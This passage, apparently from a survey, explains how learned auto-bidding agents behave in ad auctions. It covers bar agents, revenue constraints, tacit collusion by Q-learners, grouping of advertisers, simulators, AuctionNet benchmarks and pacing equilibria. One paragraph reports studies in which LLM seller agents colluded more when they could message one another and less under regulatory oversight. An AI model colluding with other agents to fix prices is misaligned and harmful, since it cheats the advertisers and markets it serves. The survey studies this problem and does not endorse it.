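The total stops rising once B's bid falls to ¥2, because A can already buy everything, but nothing in the reward pushes the bids up again. In *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search* (2021), another paper from Alibaba, Guan, Wu and colleagues note that advertisers who still bid by hand limit the fall in prices. That protection weakens as more of them switch to auto-bidders.

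### Bar agents

MAAB, Wen and colleagues' system, counters low bids with a second set of learning agents. Each auto-bidder has its own bar agent, which receives the same observation of budget, impression value and time left. The auto-bidder chooses a bid b_i and the bar agent chooses a bar c_i, both from the same 21 values between 0 and 5. Only the bids go to the auction. A gate then compares the two numbers:

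z_i = 1 if b_i ≥ c_i, and 0 otherwise.

The auto-bidder's training reward is z_i times its share of the total value. The bar agent's reward is z_i × p, where p is the payment in that auction.

Suppose the bids are 3 and 2, the impression is worth 10 to the winner, and the temperature τ is 1, so the shares are worth 7.31 and 2.69. The bars are 2.5 and 2.25. The winner bids above its bar, so it receives its 7.31, and its bar agent receives the payment of 2. The loser bids below its bar, so it and its bar agent both receive nothing. If the loser raises its bid to 2.25, it still loses the impression, but its reward becomes 3.21 and the winner pays 2.25.

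The bar agent gains from a high payment and the auto-bidder from saving money, so their aims conflict. Neither earns anything if the bar is too high, so a bar agent does best with the highest bar that its auto-bidder will still clear. Wen and colleagues added the gate because they expected that a bar agent rewarded only with the payment would set extremely high bars.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so mainly the runner-up's bar raises revenue. A bar agent earns the same payment whoever wins, so only the auto-bidders' own rewards protect social welfare.

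After training, the platform discards the bar agents. The auto-bidders keep bidding higher because they learned their policies when low bids earned nothing. If the platform retrained them without the bar agents, the shared part of their reward would presumably lead them back to low bids.

### Bars compared with reserve prices

A reserve price is a minimum that the auction enforces. If the bids are 3 and 1 and the reserve is 2, the winner pays 2. A bar of 2 can produce the same price if the losing agent learns in training to bid 2. But if that agent runs out of money, the winner pays the next highest bid, which may be zero, whereas under the reserve it still pays 2. A reserve, unlike a bar, also applies to manual bids and can leave an impression unsold.

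Wen and colleagues prefer bars partly because the platform can keep its GSP auction unchanged. They add that the usual theory of reserve prices assumes that bidders don't cooperate. They did not compare their bars with a reserve price, so it's unclear which would do better.

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2023) describes advertisers' complaints that reserve prices in second-price display auctions were opaque and that sellers could manipulate them. A bar applied in training would be even harder for an advertiser to detect, because it appears nowhere in the auction's rules.

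### What the bars add

To isolate the effect of the bars, Wen and colleagues kept the reward split and changed only the bar. They used the Alibaba search data with unequal budgets but doubled the total budget to make the effect on prices easier to see. The table shows means and standard deviations.

| Bar used in training | Social welfare | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.0 ± 3.3 | 99.6 ± 18.2 |
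| Fixed at 1 | 104.5 ± 1.4 | 114.3 ± 17.1 |
| Fixed at 4 | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 164.9 ± 1.3 |
| Learned | 103.9 ± 1.2 | 134.6 ± 8.2 |

A fixed bar of 4 raised revenue by 66% and lowered welfare by 4.5%. It leaves an agent only five possible bids, from 4 to 5, so the agent has little room to save money for better impressions. A fixed bar of 1 still allows 17 of the 21 bids and changed revenue and welfare much less. The learned bars raised revenue by 35% and barely changed average welfare.

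The revenue gain from learned bars is uncertain. If each figure comes from three runs, as in the paper's other offline tests, the 95% confidence interval for the gain of 35.0 is about −3 to +73. The gain over a fixed bar of 1 is even less certain. There is stronger evidence that setting the bar too high lowers welfare, since the fixed bar of 4 gave lower welfare than the learned bars by more than chance would easily explain.

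Revenue also varied less with the learned bars, with a standard deviation of 8.2 against 18.2 without them, though three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

### Do advertisers pay for the bar?

An advertiser could object that the bars benefit only the platform. In the ablation, advertisers as a group won the same value with learned bars as without them but paid 35% more, so they received about 26% less value per yuan.

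One reply is that the advertisers asked the auto-bidder for the most value within a budget and did not ask it to save money. Bichler and colleagues describe the same arrangement in display advertising, where an advertiser hands over a campaign budget and does not want any of it back. But they also report that advertisers judge bidding firms by return on investment, and the bar does harm advertisers by that measure.

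Bars make advertisers pay more than they would if their agents colluded, but ordinary competing auto-bidders wouldn't collude. In its live test, MAAB gave advertisers more value for less money than self-interested agents did. With self-interested agents as the baseline, the bars return part of the gain from cooperation to the platform. The ablation can't confirm this for larger budgets because it didn't include self-interested agents.

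Guan and colleagues argue for sharing the gain with the platform because a platform that loses revenue when advertisers cooperate has no motive to help them. This justifies some protection for revenue but doesn't establish how much. In MAAB, the only limit on a bar is the auto-bidder's refusal to follow it, and the bar agent's reward doesn't account for the advertiser's results.

### A constraint on platform revenue

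Guan and colleagues write the platform's share into the problem directly. Their system, MACG (Multi-Agent Cooperative bidding Games), serves Taobao advertisers who want clicks, sales or additions to shopping carts. It pursues these goals together with a common one, the total sales of all advertisers, including those who bid by hand. Besides limits on budgets and on the cost per click, the formal problem has two protective conditions:

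- Platform revenue must be at least a fraction η of total sales.
- Each advertiser using the system must get at least a minimum result, which should be no worse than it would get by bidding for itself.

The training score is looser than these conditions. It compares MACG with OCPC, the bidding method Alibaba already used:

M₀ = (sales / OCPC sales) − 1 − |(revenue / OCPC revenue) − 1|.

If sales rise by 10% and revenue falls by 6%, the score is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. It is also 0.04 if revenue rises by 6%, because Guan and colleagues did not want advertisers to buy better results with higher spending. This makes the score more even-handed than MAAB's bars, but it is still positive when revenue falls, as long as sales rise by a larger percentage. The score also has no minimum for individual advertisers. It pools advertisers with the same goal and adds a weighted score for whichever of the three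 groups is doing worst.

MACG calculates each bid as b = a × b_own + (1 − a) × b_common, where b_own reflects the advertiser's own goal and b_common reflects expected sales. A small neural network sets the weight a in each auction. Suppose a click brings expected sales of ¥4, and the advertisers in the auction have spent an average of ¥0.10 per yuan of sales. The reference for b_common is then ¥0.40, and another network can set b_common within 30% of that, between ¥0.28 and ¥0.52. b_own must also stay within 30% of its own reference.

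Instead of a critic, MACG uses an evolutionary strategy:

1. Generate 10,000 versions of the system's 180 parameters.
2. Replay a day of auctions with each version and calculate its score.
3. Keep the best versions, leaving out any that do worse than the previous round's best on either the common score or the weakest group's score.
4. Make small random changes to the survivors to create the next 10,000 versions, and repeat.

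The scores levelled off after about ten rounds. Guan and colleagues then tested the system on a sample of about a billion Taobao auctions from 9 August 2020 and compared its results with those of OCPC.

| Method | Common score | Clicks group | Sales group | Carts group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCPC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 104.5 | 94.5 | 104.3 | 98.7 |
| DCMAB | 106.7 | 96.6 | 106.4 | 99.4 |
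| MACG | 111.6 | 106.2 | 107.2 | 112.9 |

A second test day gave similar figures. MACG's advantage in clicks and cart additions is partly due to the set-up, because the two reinforcement learning methods trained only to raise sales. But MACG was slightly ahead even on sales.

The live test ran from 12 to 26 September 2020, with MACG handling 20% of search traffic and OCPC another 20%. The common score rose by 4.42% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points across days. If the published figure follows the formula, sales must have risen by at least that much, since the score subtracts any change in revenue.

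None of these results shows that the revenue term prevented collusion, because Guan and colleagues never test their method without it and do not report platform revenue separately. The limits on each bid may prevent much of the collusion, since they rule out bids close to zero regardless of what the score rewards.

### Low bids from self-interested learners

Agents can bid low even when each is trained only to maximize its own profit. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulates two bidders who both value every impression at 1 and can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each bidder is a simple Q-learner whose reward is value minus payment. It has no budget limit, and its only record of past auctions is its current estimate of what each bid earns.

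They ran each auction rule 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. Under the second-price rule, both agents settled on 0.95, the competitive outcome. Under the first-price rule, average revenue was only 0.24. The low bids persist through a cycle:

1. Both agents bid 0.30. Each wins half the auctions and earns (1 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.35 per auction.
2. One agent tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65, so it switches to 0.35.
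3. The other now earns nothing and tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each then earns 0.325.
4. The first agent has not updated its estimate for 0.30 since it stopped using that bid, so 0.30 still looks better than 0.35. It tries going back, and when both agents happen to try lower bids together, they return to 0.30.

A first-price winner gains by cutting its bid to just above its rival's, so when the two agents' bids match again, they tend to be low. A second-price winner pays its rival's bid, so it earns the same whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. It has no reason to lower its bid, and the loser has to raise its own to win.

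Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against others. When they started both agents at 0.40 with enough exploration, second-price bids climbed back to the top while first-price bids stayed low, so second-price agents don't just fail to find the low bids. The difference between the rules remained when exploration was limited to neighbouring bids. An artificial push towards lower bids produced low prices under both rules, which supports the explanation.

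Game theory, by contrast, predicts that patient bidders who observe who wins can collude by taking turns, and that this is easier to sustain under the second-price rule. The bidder whose turn it is bids 0.95 but pays only its rival's 0.05, while a rival who cheated would pay 0.95. Banchio and Skrzypacz's formulas imply that, with these 19 bids, taking turns requires a discount factor of only about 0.03 under the second-price rule, compared with 0.63 under the first-price rule. Their agents can't learn to take turns because they don't remember who won last, so the second-price result may not hold for agents with more memory.

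### What makes low bids appear or disappear

Banchio and Skrzypacz varied the first-price auction in several ways:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents learn the lowest winning bid and update their estimates for every bid | Bids close to competitive, around 0.90 |
| Agents never stop exploring | Bids still low, moving among several levels |
| Agents can choose not to take part | More runs end at the lowest bid, 0.05 |
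| Reserve price of 0.20 | Bids shift upwards, mostly because those below 0.20 are no longer possible |
| A third learning agent | Low bids less common, but they return when γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999 |
| An outside bid drawn at random between 0 and 1 | Most bids at 0.60 or 0.65, above the 0.50 that would be best for the two agents together |

Feedback has the largest effect because it corrects the outdated estimate in the cycle's last step. An agent that knows its rival bid 0.35 can calculate that a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing. Google began giving bidders this information when its display exchange switched to first-price auctions. But Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents that remember recent bids could instead use this information to coordinate.

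Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low first-price bids, but the effect disappeared when the two Q-learners had different settings, such as learning rates, or when a Q-learner faced another common type of algorithm. Such differences are plausible when independent firms bid for advertisers, but less likely when one platform supplies all the auto-bidders. MAAB's bidding agents even share one set of network parameters.

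Bichler and colleagues also show that first-price revenue can be low without collusion. When bidders maximize return on investment and competition is weak, a first-price auction earns less than a second-price one even in equilibrium.

In a larger set of simulations, the auction rule mattered less than the amount of competition. Rawat's *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023, revised March 2026) varied many features of the market and the algorithms at once. For Q-learners with constant values, the choice between first and second price made almost no difference to revenue, while the number of bidders changed it by about 11% of the average. With contextual bandits, which learn from each auction separately, second-price auctions earned more than first-price ones.

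The ranking reversed for agents that pace a budget by adjusting α, as many real auto-bidders do. They produced more revenue under the first-price rule, and budget tightness mattered most. Rawat warns that budget pacing lowers bids, which looks like collusion in the data but calls for the opposite remedy.

The auctions in these experiments all sell one item at a time, so the results don't establish what self-interested agents would do in a GSP auction with several slots. The first-price results apply most directly to display exchanges, while the evidence from Alibaba's search auctions suggests that shared reward is the main danger.

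### More capable learners

Much of the evidence on more advanced algorithms comes from studies of sellers setting prices, where collusion means prices that are too high. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares simple Q-learning with methods based on neural networks. Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience colluded less than those that reuse old data, and the paper attributes this to better exploration. DCMAB and MAAB both train from a replay memory, so they belong to the more collusive type, though nobody has shown that the result carries over to ad auctions.

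Electricity generators also bid in auctions, and *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that multi-agent reinforcement learning led them to more profitable outcomes than competition would allow, particularly when network capacity limited who could supply whom. The paper describes its findings as an alarm bell rather than as conclusive.

Language models respond to instructions as well as to rewards. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another, and less under regulatory oversight. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a pricing experiment in which prices fell from 42% above the competitive level to 2% below it when the researchers added an instruction to avoid collusion. A Q-learner can't be given instructions, so its designer has to change the reward, the algorithm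 or the market.

Some algorithms provably avoid collusion in certain markets. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, study agents that learn to drop any action that has almost always done worse than some alternative. Two such agents end up close to competitive prices in a standard pricing game. The underlying theorem applies to any finite game, but it rules out only actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the rivals do. It rules out no bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction. For example, bids of 0.05 and 0.10 both earn zero against a rival's bid of 0.95, so neither is always worse than the other.

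Nisan and Zerah explain that Q-learners can collude because they accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which the non-colluding agents they study cannot do. Budgets raise a further difficulty because an auto-bidder needs the same foresight to manage its spending.

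## Grouping advertisers, simulating auctions and deployment

DCMAB and MAAB each train three agents, but a platform like Taobao has hundreds of thousands of advertisers. Giving every advertiser its own agent causes problems with rewards, exploration and the size of the critic.

Jin and colleagues used data covering 294,768 merchants but only 203,195 training impressions. Each impression has three ad slots, so there are about two ad displays per merchant. If shoppers click 5% of ads and 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, one display in a thousand produces a sale. With one agent per merchant, most agents would never receive a reward. A simulator can reduce this problem by rewarding agents for predicted sales after each win, but an agent that wins twice still learns very little.

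Exploration gets noisier as agents are added. Wen and colleagues let each MAAB agent choose a random bid in 5% of its decisions, even late in training. With three agents, all of them follow their learned policies in 86% of steps. With 30 agents, the figure is 21%, and it would be close to zero with one agent for each of the nearly 400 ads that compete for each impression in Alibaba's search data. This makes it harder to determine whether an agent's result came from its own bid or from another agent's random one.

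DCMAB's critic takes four numbers for each pair of merchant group and shopper group: spending, sales, the action, and how often the action applied. With three merchant groups and three shopper groups, that makes 36 numbers, plus the shopper features. If each of the 294,768 merchants were a separate agent and there were still three shopper groups, each agent would need its own critic, which would take about 3.5 million numbers plus the shopper features.

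### Grouping merchants by sales

Jin and colleagues rank merchants by their sales in recent logs and divide the ranking into groups that each enter about the same number of auctions. High-selling merchants enter more auctions, so their groups have fewer members. For example, if six merchants, ranked from highest sales to lowest, enter 600, 300, 300, 200, 200 and 200 auctions, three groups with 600 entries each would contain one, two and three merchants. The researchers group shoppers the same way, by spending, and repeat the grouping before each round of training.

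This balances how often the groups meet in auctions, but not how much they sell. With manual bids, one of the three groups made 80% of all sales in the test.

Jin and colleagues tried 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 and 30 merchant groups, with both self-interested and shared rewards. Total sales rose as the number of groups increased to three, stayed about the same with four, and then fell. With many groups, the agents bid high in the first hour and ran out of money, although they would have done better to save some for cheaper auctions later.

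More groups should in principle allow better results, because ten small groups can bid the same as one large group or differ where that helps. The decline therefore reflects how well the agents learn. For self-interested agents, the best explanation is fierce competition. Agents with a shared reward have no reason to outbid one another, so the more likely causes are noise from exploration and the difficulty of detecting one agent's effect on the total.

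### MAAB's mean agents

Wen and colleagues group advertisers by what they want: clicks, purchases or additions to shopping carts. Each group has a "mean agent", which observes an average budget, the average value of the current impressions and the time left, and chooses one mean bid. In training, each advertiser's bid is

the group's mean bid × (the impression's value to the advertiser / the group's mean value),

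where the ratio in brackets can't exceed 3. Suppose the group wants clicks, so that an impression's value is the predicted chance of a click. The mean value is 4% and the agent chooses a mean bid of ¥2.

| Advertiser | Chance of a click | Ratio to the mean | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.5 | ¥1 |
| B | 4% | 1 | ¥2 |
| C | 16% | 4, cut to 3 | ¥6 |

The formula resembles the proportional rule, with one multiplier for the whole group. But the auction also ranks ads by bid times pCTR, so the chance of a click counts twice. C's ranking score is 0.16 × 6 = 0.96 and A's is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. C scores 48 times as high as A, though the impression is worth only eight times as much to C. The upper limit of 3 keeps the gap between their scores from being larger.

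Individual budgets are a larger problem, because a single multiplier suits every member only if their budgets are similar. If one advertiser has ¥100 and another has ¥900, a bid planned for the average of ¥500 uses up the first budget early and may leave much of the second unspent.

The offline test could not reveal this because it in effect measured how well three agents spent three pooled budgets. Wen and colleagues gave every advertiser the same budget as its group's mean agent, then deducted the whole group's payments from the agent's budget, so the group always ran out of money before any member could reach its own limit.

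The live system drops the scaling formula and feeds each ad's own data into the group's network, so one network can produce different bids for advertisers with different budgets. However, Wen and colleagues' published training method trains the network on group averages, so an advertiser far from the average may have data unlike anything the network was trained on.

### Rivalry inside a group

Mou and colleagues object that grouping advertisers ignores competition within a group. Their objection applies to both systems, because grouping by sales or by goal can easily put two sellers of the same kind of phone under one agent.

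Suppose two members of a group bid ¥6 and ¥4 for an impression, and the best outside bid is ¥1. The winner pays ¥4. If the group's agent halves both bids to ¥3 and ¥2, the same advertiser wins but pays ¥2. The group gets the same value for half the money, so the agent gains. The losing member might prefer to outbid the other, but no agent represents its interest alone.

A "self-interested" reward for a group is therefore a shared reward for its members and creates the same incentive to bid low. Using fewer groups makes training easier but puts more rivals under one agent. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues measured how grouping affects prices when members of the same group bid against each other.

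### Replaying logged auctions

Untrained agents would waste advertisers' money in live auctions, so both research teams trained and tested their agents on logs first. A platform's log contains the bids and predicted rates of all candidate ads, so a simulator can change some bids, rank the ads again and calculate new prices.

In the auction from the background section, A bids ¥2.00 with a pCTR of 5%, B bids ¥3.00 with 3%, and C bids ¥1.00 with 4% and gets no slot. If C's agent raises its bid to ¥3.00, C's score becomes 0.12 and it moves above A, whose score is 0.10. C now pays 0.10 / 0.04 = ¥2.50 per click. The simulator deducts the expected payment, 0.04 × 2.50 = ¥0.10, and adds C's predicted sales to the agent's reward.

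This calculation reliably shows who would have won and at what price, given the other bids. It can't show whether the shopper would have clicked C's ad, because the log contains only a forecast for an ad that wasn't shown. It also keeps the original sequence of page loads, so a shopper who buys a phone in the simulation may still be searching for one an hour later. Rivals can respond to each other only if the simulator controls them, as it does when all three merchant groups learn together, and not if their bids come straight from the log.

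Jin and colleagues built their simulator with the same data flow as Taobao's live system. Each training run took about four hours on 40 machines. They planned a live test, but all the results in their paper come from the simulator.

A central server updates DCMAB's spending and sales figures only once an hour, so the agents react slowly. If a rival group runs out of money ten minutes into the hour, the other agents can't take advantage of that for another 50 minutes.

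Wen and colleagues then ran a live test, updating the networks every two hours to limit how far the agents could fall behind a changing market. They updated the baseline just as often, so the test does not show how much the frequent updates contributed.

### AuctionNet

Su and colleagues built AuctionNet partly because researchers outside a platform rarely have access to such logs. Earlier public simulators left out important parts of the problem. AuctionGym has no budgets that carry over from one auction to the next, and AdCraft draws rivals' bids from a fixed type of distribution.

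AuctionNet generates its impressions instead of copying them from logs, which reduces the risk of exposing data about real shoppers. A diffusion model generates a shopper's features, and a second network predicts what the impression is worth to each kind of advertiser at that time of day. The simulator treats these predictions as exact, so its agents never lose money because of a bad forecast.

Overall patterns were similar among 100,000 generated shoppers and 100,000 real ones, but some details were wrong, such as the share of shoppers at each membership level. The check on predicted values is harder to interpret because Su and colleagues compare a mean squared error with a standard deviation, which has different units. If the published errors are actually root mean squared errors, as their size suggests, the error is 28% of the standard deviation when values vary over time, but 87% when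 they vary between product categories. AuctionNet may therefore misrepresent which advertisers want the same impressions.

The published dataset contains 10 million impressions in 21 periods, each with 48 steps. For each impression, it records the bids and results of 48 agents, which gives more than 500 million records.

Su and colleagues also compared several bidding methods. The best was online linear programming, which solves the knapsack problem again at each step, buying the best value for money first. It beat reinforcement learning and a Decision Transformer, though the researchers had not adapted either to bidding. They reported only the best agent for each method, which favours methods with more agents in the test.

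AuctionNet provided the market for a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. More than 1,500 teams took part over four months. Xu, Zhang and colleagues present the task in *Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Auctions* as a game against many competitors whose strategies change rapidly, but the successful entries concentrated on improving a single bidder.

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *General Track Winner (MingGeZheJiu) Presentation* that their winning bidder in the general track chose bids with a linear formula rather than a neural network. The formula's parameters change over time to follow regular patterns in the value of impressions. The team tuned these parameters in an offline simulator and refined them with feedback from the competition.

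Chiappa and Gangopadhyay, in *General Track Winner (Dsat2) Presentation*, use full knowledge of a past campaign to calculate nearly ideal bids, then train an agent to imitate them using only the information available at the time. Their team came first in the official phase and sixth in the final.

Gao, Mao and colleagues won a second track, for generative models, with an improved Decision Transformer, described in *AIGB Track Winner (KGAB) Presentation* (2024). A Decision Transformer learns from logged campaigns, each written as a sequence of states, multipliers and the value still to come. The platform enters a high target for that value, and the model predicts the multiplier that went with such results in the logs.

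### Where the scores stand

Most new bidders in 2025 and 2026 are generative models of this kind, often trained further to improve the policy. Each usually bids for one advertiser and treats that advertiser's rivals as part of the environment.

The standard AuctionNet score is the number of conversions (sales or other actions the advertiser wants), reduced if they cost more than the advertiser's target. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) gives the reduction as a multiplier of (target cost / actual cost)². An agent that wins 400 conversions at 20% above the target cost scores 400 / 1.2², or about 278.

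*AIGB-R1* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 methods. Its own method scores 385, followed by GAVE at 376. A plain Decision Transformer scores 329, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), the best of the older reinforcement learning methods, scores 281. GAVE comes from the team that won the generative track, and *Generative Auto-bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (2025) reports that it also beat existing methods in live tests.

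In AIGB-R1, a language model with 32 billion parameters reads the advertiser's goals and past results before each bidding period and writes a short strategy. A much smaller Decision Transformer then sets the multipliers at each step. Dou and colleagues divided the work this way because language models are too slow and imprecise with numbers to set the multipliers. Without the language model, the score fell from 385 to 367.

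Small differences between these scores mean little, because results for the same method vary from paper to paper. *SEGB* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from the online retailer JD.com, reports 326 for IQL, while Dou and colleagues report 281. This 45-point gap is five times AIGB-R1's lead over GAVE.

The comparisons by Dou and colleagues, in *PlatformBid* and in *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* all omit online linear programming, the best method when AuctionNet came out. The newer bidders have clearly improved on older learned ones, but these comparisons don't show how much better they are than a simple optimisation method.

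### Learning more than the logs contain

A model trained on logs has trouble with bids that nobody has tried. In *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a diffusion bidder only on AuctionNet campaigns between the 10th and 30th percentiles of performance. It scored 65. Training it repeatedly on its own simulated campaigns raised the score to 78, where it levelled off. The same model scored 102 when trained on the full dataset.

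They then added a second network to measure how unusual a campaign is, and steered the bidder towards campaigns that were unusual and likely to succeed. The score reached 108 after three rounds. The method depends on trying the new campaigns in a simulator and keeping the results as training data.

Researchers disagree about whether simulators are good enough for training bidding policies. Dou and colleagues use one to improve AIGB-R1 after its initial training. SEGB avoids simulators because, its developers argue, prediction errors would build up over the 48 steps of a campaign. It predicts only the next state, such as the remaining budget, and uses that forecast to choose a bid. To improve the policy further, it samples several bids and favours those that a critic, also trained on logs, rates above the others. This avoids simulator errors, but the critic's ratings of unfamiliar bids can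 also be wrong.

### When every advertiser gets the new bidder

According to PlatformBid, the standard AuctionNet test replaces one advertiser at a time and keeps the others' logged bids. This is a reasonable way to choose a bidder for one advertiser, but a platform may give the same bidder to every advertiser. PlatformBid's developers, some of whom work at Kuaishou, therefore ran tests in which all 48 advertisers used the same method and bid at the same time.

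| Method | Score against logged bids (Dou and colleagues) | Score when all 48 use it (PlatformBid) |
|---|---|---|
| GAVE | 376 | 242 |
| GAS | 359 | 314 |
| DT-score | 334 | 312 |
| Decision Transformer | 329 | 288 |
| CBD | 298 | 189 |
| IQL | 281 | 290 |

The two columns come from different set-ups, so only the rankings are comparable. GAVE falls from first to fifth and IQL rises from last to third. When every advertiser used GAVE, they spent their entire budgets, and two-thirds of them paid more per conversion than their target. This is probably because bidding aggressively helps one advertiser if the others' bids stay fixed, but raises prices if everyone does it.

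Differences in implementation may explain part of the change. But GAVE goes from 47 points above the Decision Transformer to 46 below it, a swing about twice the gap between the published scores for IQL.

Agents trained one at a time can also end up bidding low together. In another PlatformBid test, half the advertisers used a plain Decision Transformer and the other half used the method being tested. When conversions were rare, the best method was DT-score, a Decision Transformer trained to raise the score instead of the number of conversions. Its conversions cost 37% less than the advertisers' target. PlatformBid's developers attribute this to the two models being so similar that both halves bid low.

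They had already set a minimum price at 80% of the lowest winning price in the log. When they raised it to 85%, the DT-score group's score fell from 44 to 26, while the score of their own method, BidFlow, fell only from 36 to 32. This fits their explanation that DT-score's lead depended on low prices.

### Live results and the appeal of single-agent bidders

BidFlow uses a technique related to diffusion but generates multipliers in a single step, so it is fast enough for live use. In a 13-day test on Kuaishou's live-streaming ads, BidFlow and the existing Decision Transformer each handled a third of the traffic. BidFlow raised platform revenue by 0.30% and target cost, which values conversions at the price advertisers said they would pay, by 0.68%. PlatformBid gives no confidence intervals. Kuaishou has since deployed BidFlow throughout its live-streaming ad service.

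JD.com reports a much larger gain of 10.19% in target cost for SEGB in a live test. Each gain depends on the system that the new bidder replaced, and Kuaishou had already tuned its Decision Transformer heavily, so the two results don't show that SEGB is the better bidder.

Single-agent bidders suit the data and systems that platforms already have. They can learn from existing logs without spending advertisers' money on experimental bids. One model can serve many advertisers because it takes each advertiser's budget and target as inputs, so the platform doesn't need to assign advertisers to groups or train a critic on everyone's bids. The platform can also try the model on part of its traffic and compare it with the old one. For any one advertiser among thousands, treating the market as fixed is often a good approximation.

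That approximation becomes less accurate as more advertisers receive the same model, because their bids no longer match those in the logs. Retraining on newer logs again treats the latest bids as fixed. In Wen and colleagues' offline test with equal budgets, agents trained against fixed manual bids earned the platform 21% less revenue than self-interested agents that learned together.

A single-agent bidder also gives the platform no direct way to trade one advertiser's gains against another's. MAAB makes this trade-off through its reward, and Mou and colleagues' planner makes it by choosing all the multipliers together. A platform using single-agent bidders has to manage the trade-off from outside, for example by setting minimum prices or checking the results for all advertisers before a wider launch. PlatformBid makes that check possible in simulation. However, its developers acknowledge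 that they don't model the relationships between particular advertisers, and that a real platform may have millions of advertisers.

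## Stability: whether learned bidding policies settle and hold

Researchers use words such as "stable" and "converge" for several properties of learned bidding, and a bidder can have one without the others.

| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training convergence | Rewards and losses stop changing as training continues | Plot them over the course of training |
| Repeatability | Training again from a different random start gives similar results | Compare several runs |
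| Equilibrium | No agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs | Measure exploitability, the most that an agent could gain this way |
| Steadiness in use | Bids of live agents stay level, or return to their old level after a disturbance | Record the bids over time |

Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price learners kept returning to low bids. Their average revenue would look flat on a plot, but they were not in equilibrium, because either agent could have gained by bidding slightly more. Conversely, if a market has two equilibria, two training runs may each reach equilibrium but end in different ones, so the results don't repeat.

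Jin and colleagues claim that DCMAB's central critic stabilises training and that the agents eventually reach an equilibrium. Stable training does not guarantee an equilibrium, because an actor stops changing when the critic predicts no gain from a small adjustment, even though a larger one might still increase its reward. The spread of DCMAB's results across runs is evidence only of how repeatable they are.

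### Equilibrium in bid multipliers

Most of the theory concerns agents that each scale all their values by one multiplier. Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2017), in *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets*, study such agents in second-price auctions. Agent i has a budget B_i, values item j at v_ij and bids m_i × v_ij, where the multiplier m_i lies between 0 and 1. A pacing equilibrium is a set of multipliers and a division of the items that meet three conditions:

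- The highest bidder wins each item and pays the second-highest bid. Tied bidders may split an item.
- No agent spends more than its budget.
- An agent with money left over has a multiplier of 1.

The multiplier is capped at 1 because these agents maximize value minus payment. For agents that maximize value alone, a platform usually sets a higher cap A. The same theory applies, because an agent with values v and cap A can make exactly the same bids as one with values A × v and cap 1.

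The rule about ties is essential. Suppose agent 1 has a budget of 0.50 and values two items at 1 and 0.50. Agent 2 has no budget limit and bids 0.50 and 0.125. With a multiplier just above 0.5, agent 1 wins both items and owes 0.625, which exceeds its budget. Just below 0.5, it wins only the second item and leaves most of its budget unspent. The only solution is for agent 1 to use a multiplier of exactly 0.5 and win three-quarters of the first item and all of the second, paying 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.50. In a large market, a fraction of an item can represent a share of many similar impressions.

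Conitzer and colleagues prove that every market of this kind has at least one pacing equilibrium. They smooth the auction so that bidders within a small distance ε of the top bid share the item and the penalty for overspending increases gradually. Payoffs then change continuously with the multipliers, and a standard theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium. As ε shrinks to zero, these equilibria lead to a pacing equilibrium of the original market. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) gives a simpler proof and confirms that the freedom to split tied items is necessary.

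In a pacing equilibrium, each agent's multiplier is its best response to the other agents' bids. Whether this is also a Nash equilibrium depends on what happens to an agent that runs out of money. If the auction drops such an agent, a rival may gain by raising a losing bid to drain that agent's budget. The definition of a pacing equilibrium leaves out this tactic because it treats all auctions as simultaneous.

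### Several equilibria in one market

Conitzer and colleagues also show that equilibria of the same market can differ greatly in revenue and welfare. In one example with three bidders and four items, platform revenue is 102 in one equilibrium and 3 in another. Bidders 1 and 2 each have a budget of 1, and in each equilibrium one of them bids its full values while the other bids a hundredth of its values. Bidder 3 wins the fourth item in both equilibria, but bidder 1's bid sets the price, so bidder 3 pays 100 when bidder 1 bids its full value and 1 when bidder 1 bids a hundredth of that. In another example, social welfare is 10,399 in one equilibrium and about 500 in the other.

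Equilibria can also change abruptly. Suppose A values two items at 100 each and has a budget of 1.01, while B values them at 1 and 101 and has no budget limit. Both bid their full values, A buys the first item for 1, B buys the second for 100, and revenue is 101. If A's budget falls to 0.99, it can no longer afford the first item at B's bid of 1, so it must lower its bid multiplier to 0.01 or less. B then pays at most 1 for the second item, so a budget cut of 0.02 reduces revenue from 101 to at most 2.

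Multiple equilibria may be unusual. Conitzer and colleagues searched for them in 2,450 randomly generated markets and in simplified versions of real ones, and very rarely found them. But these markets had at most ten bidders and fifteen items, because the search becomes too slow for larger ones. The researchers also found that an adaptive bidding method did better when it started from a good equilibrium they had already calculated, so the starting point can matter in practice.

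### Why no method finds an equilibrium in every market

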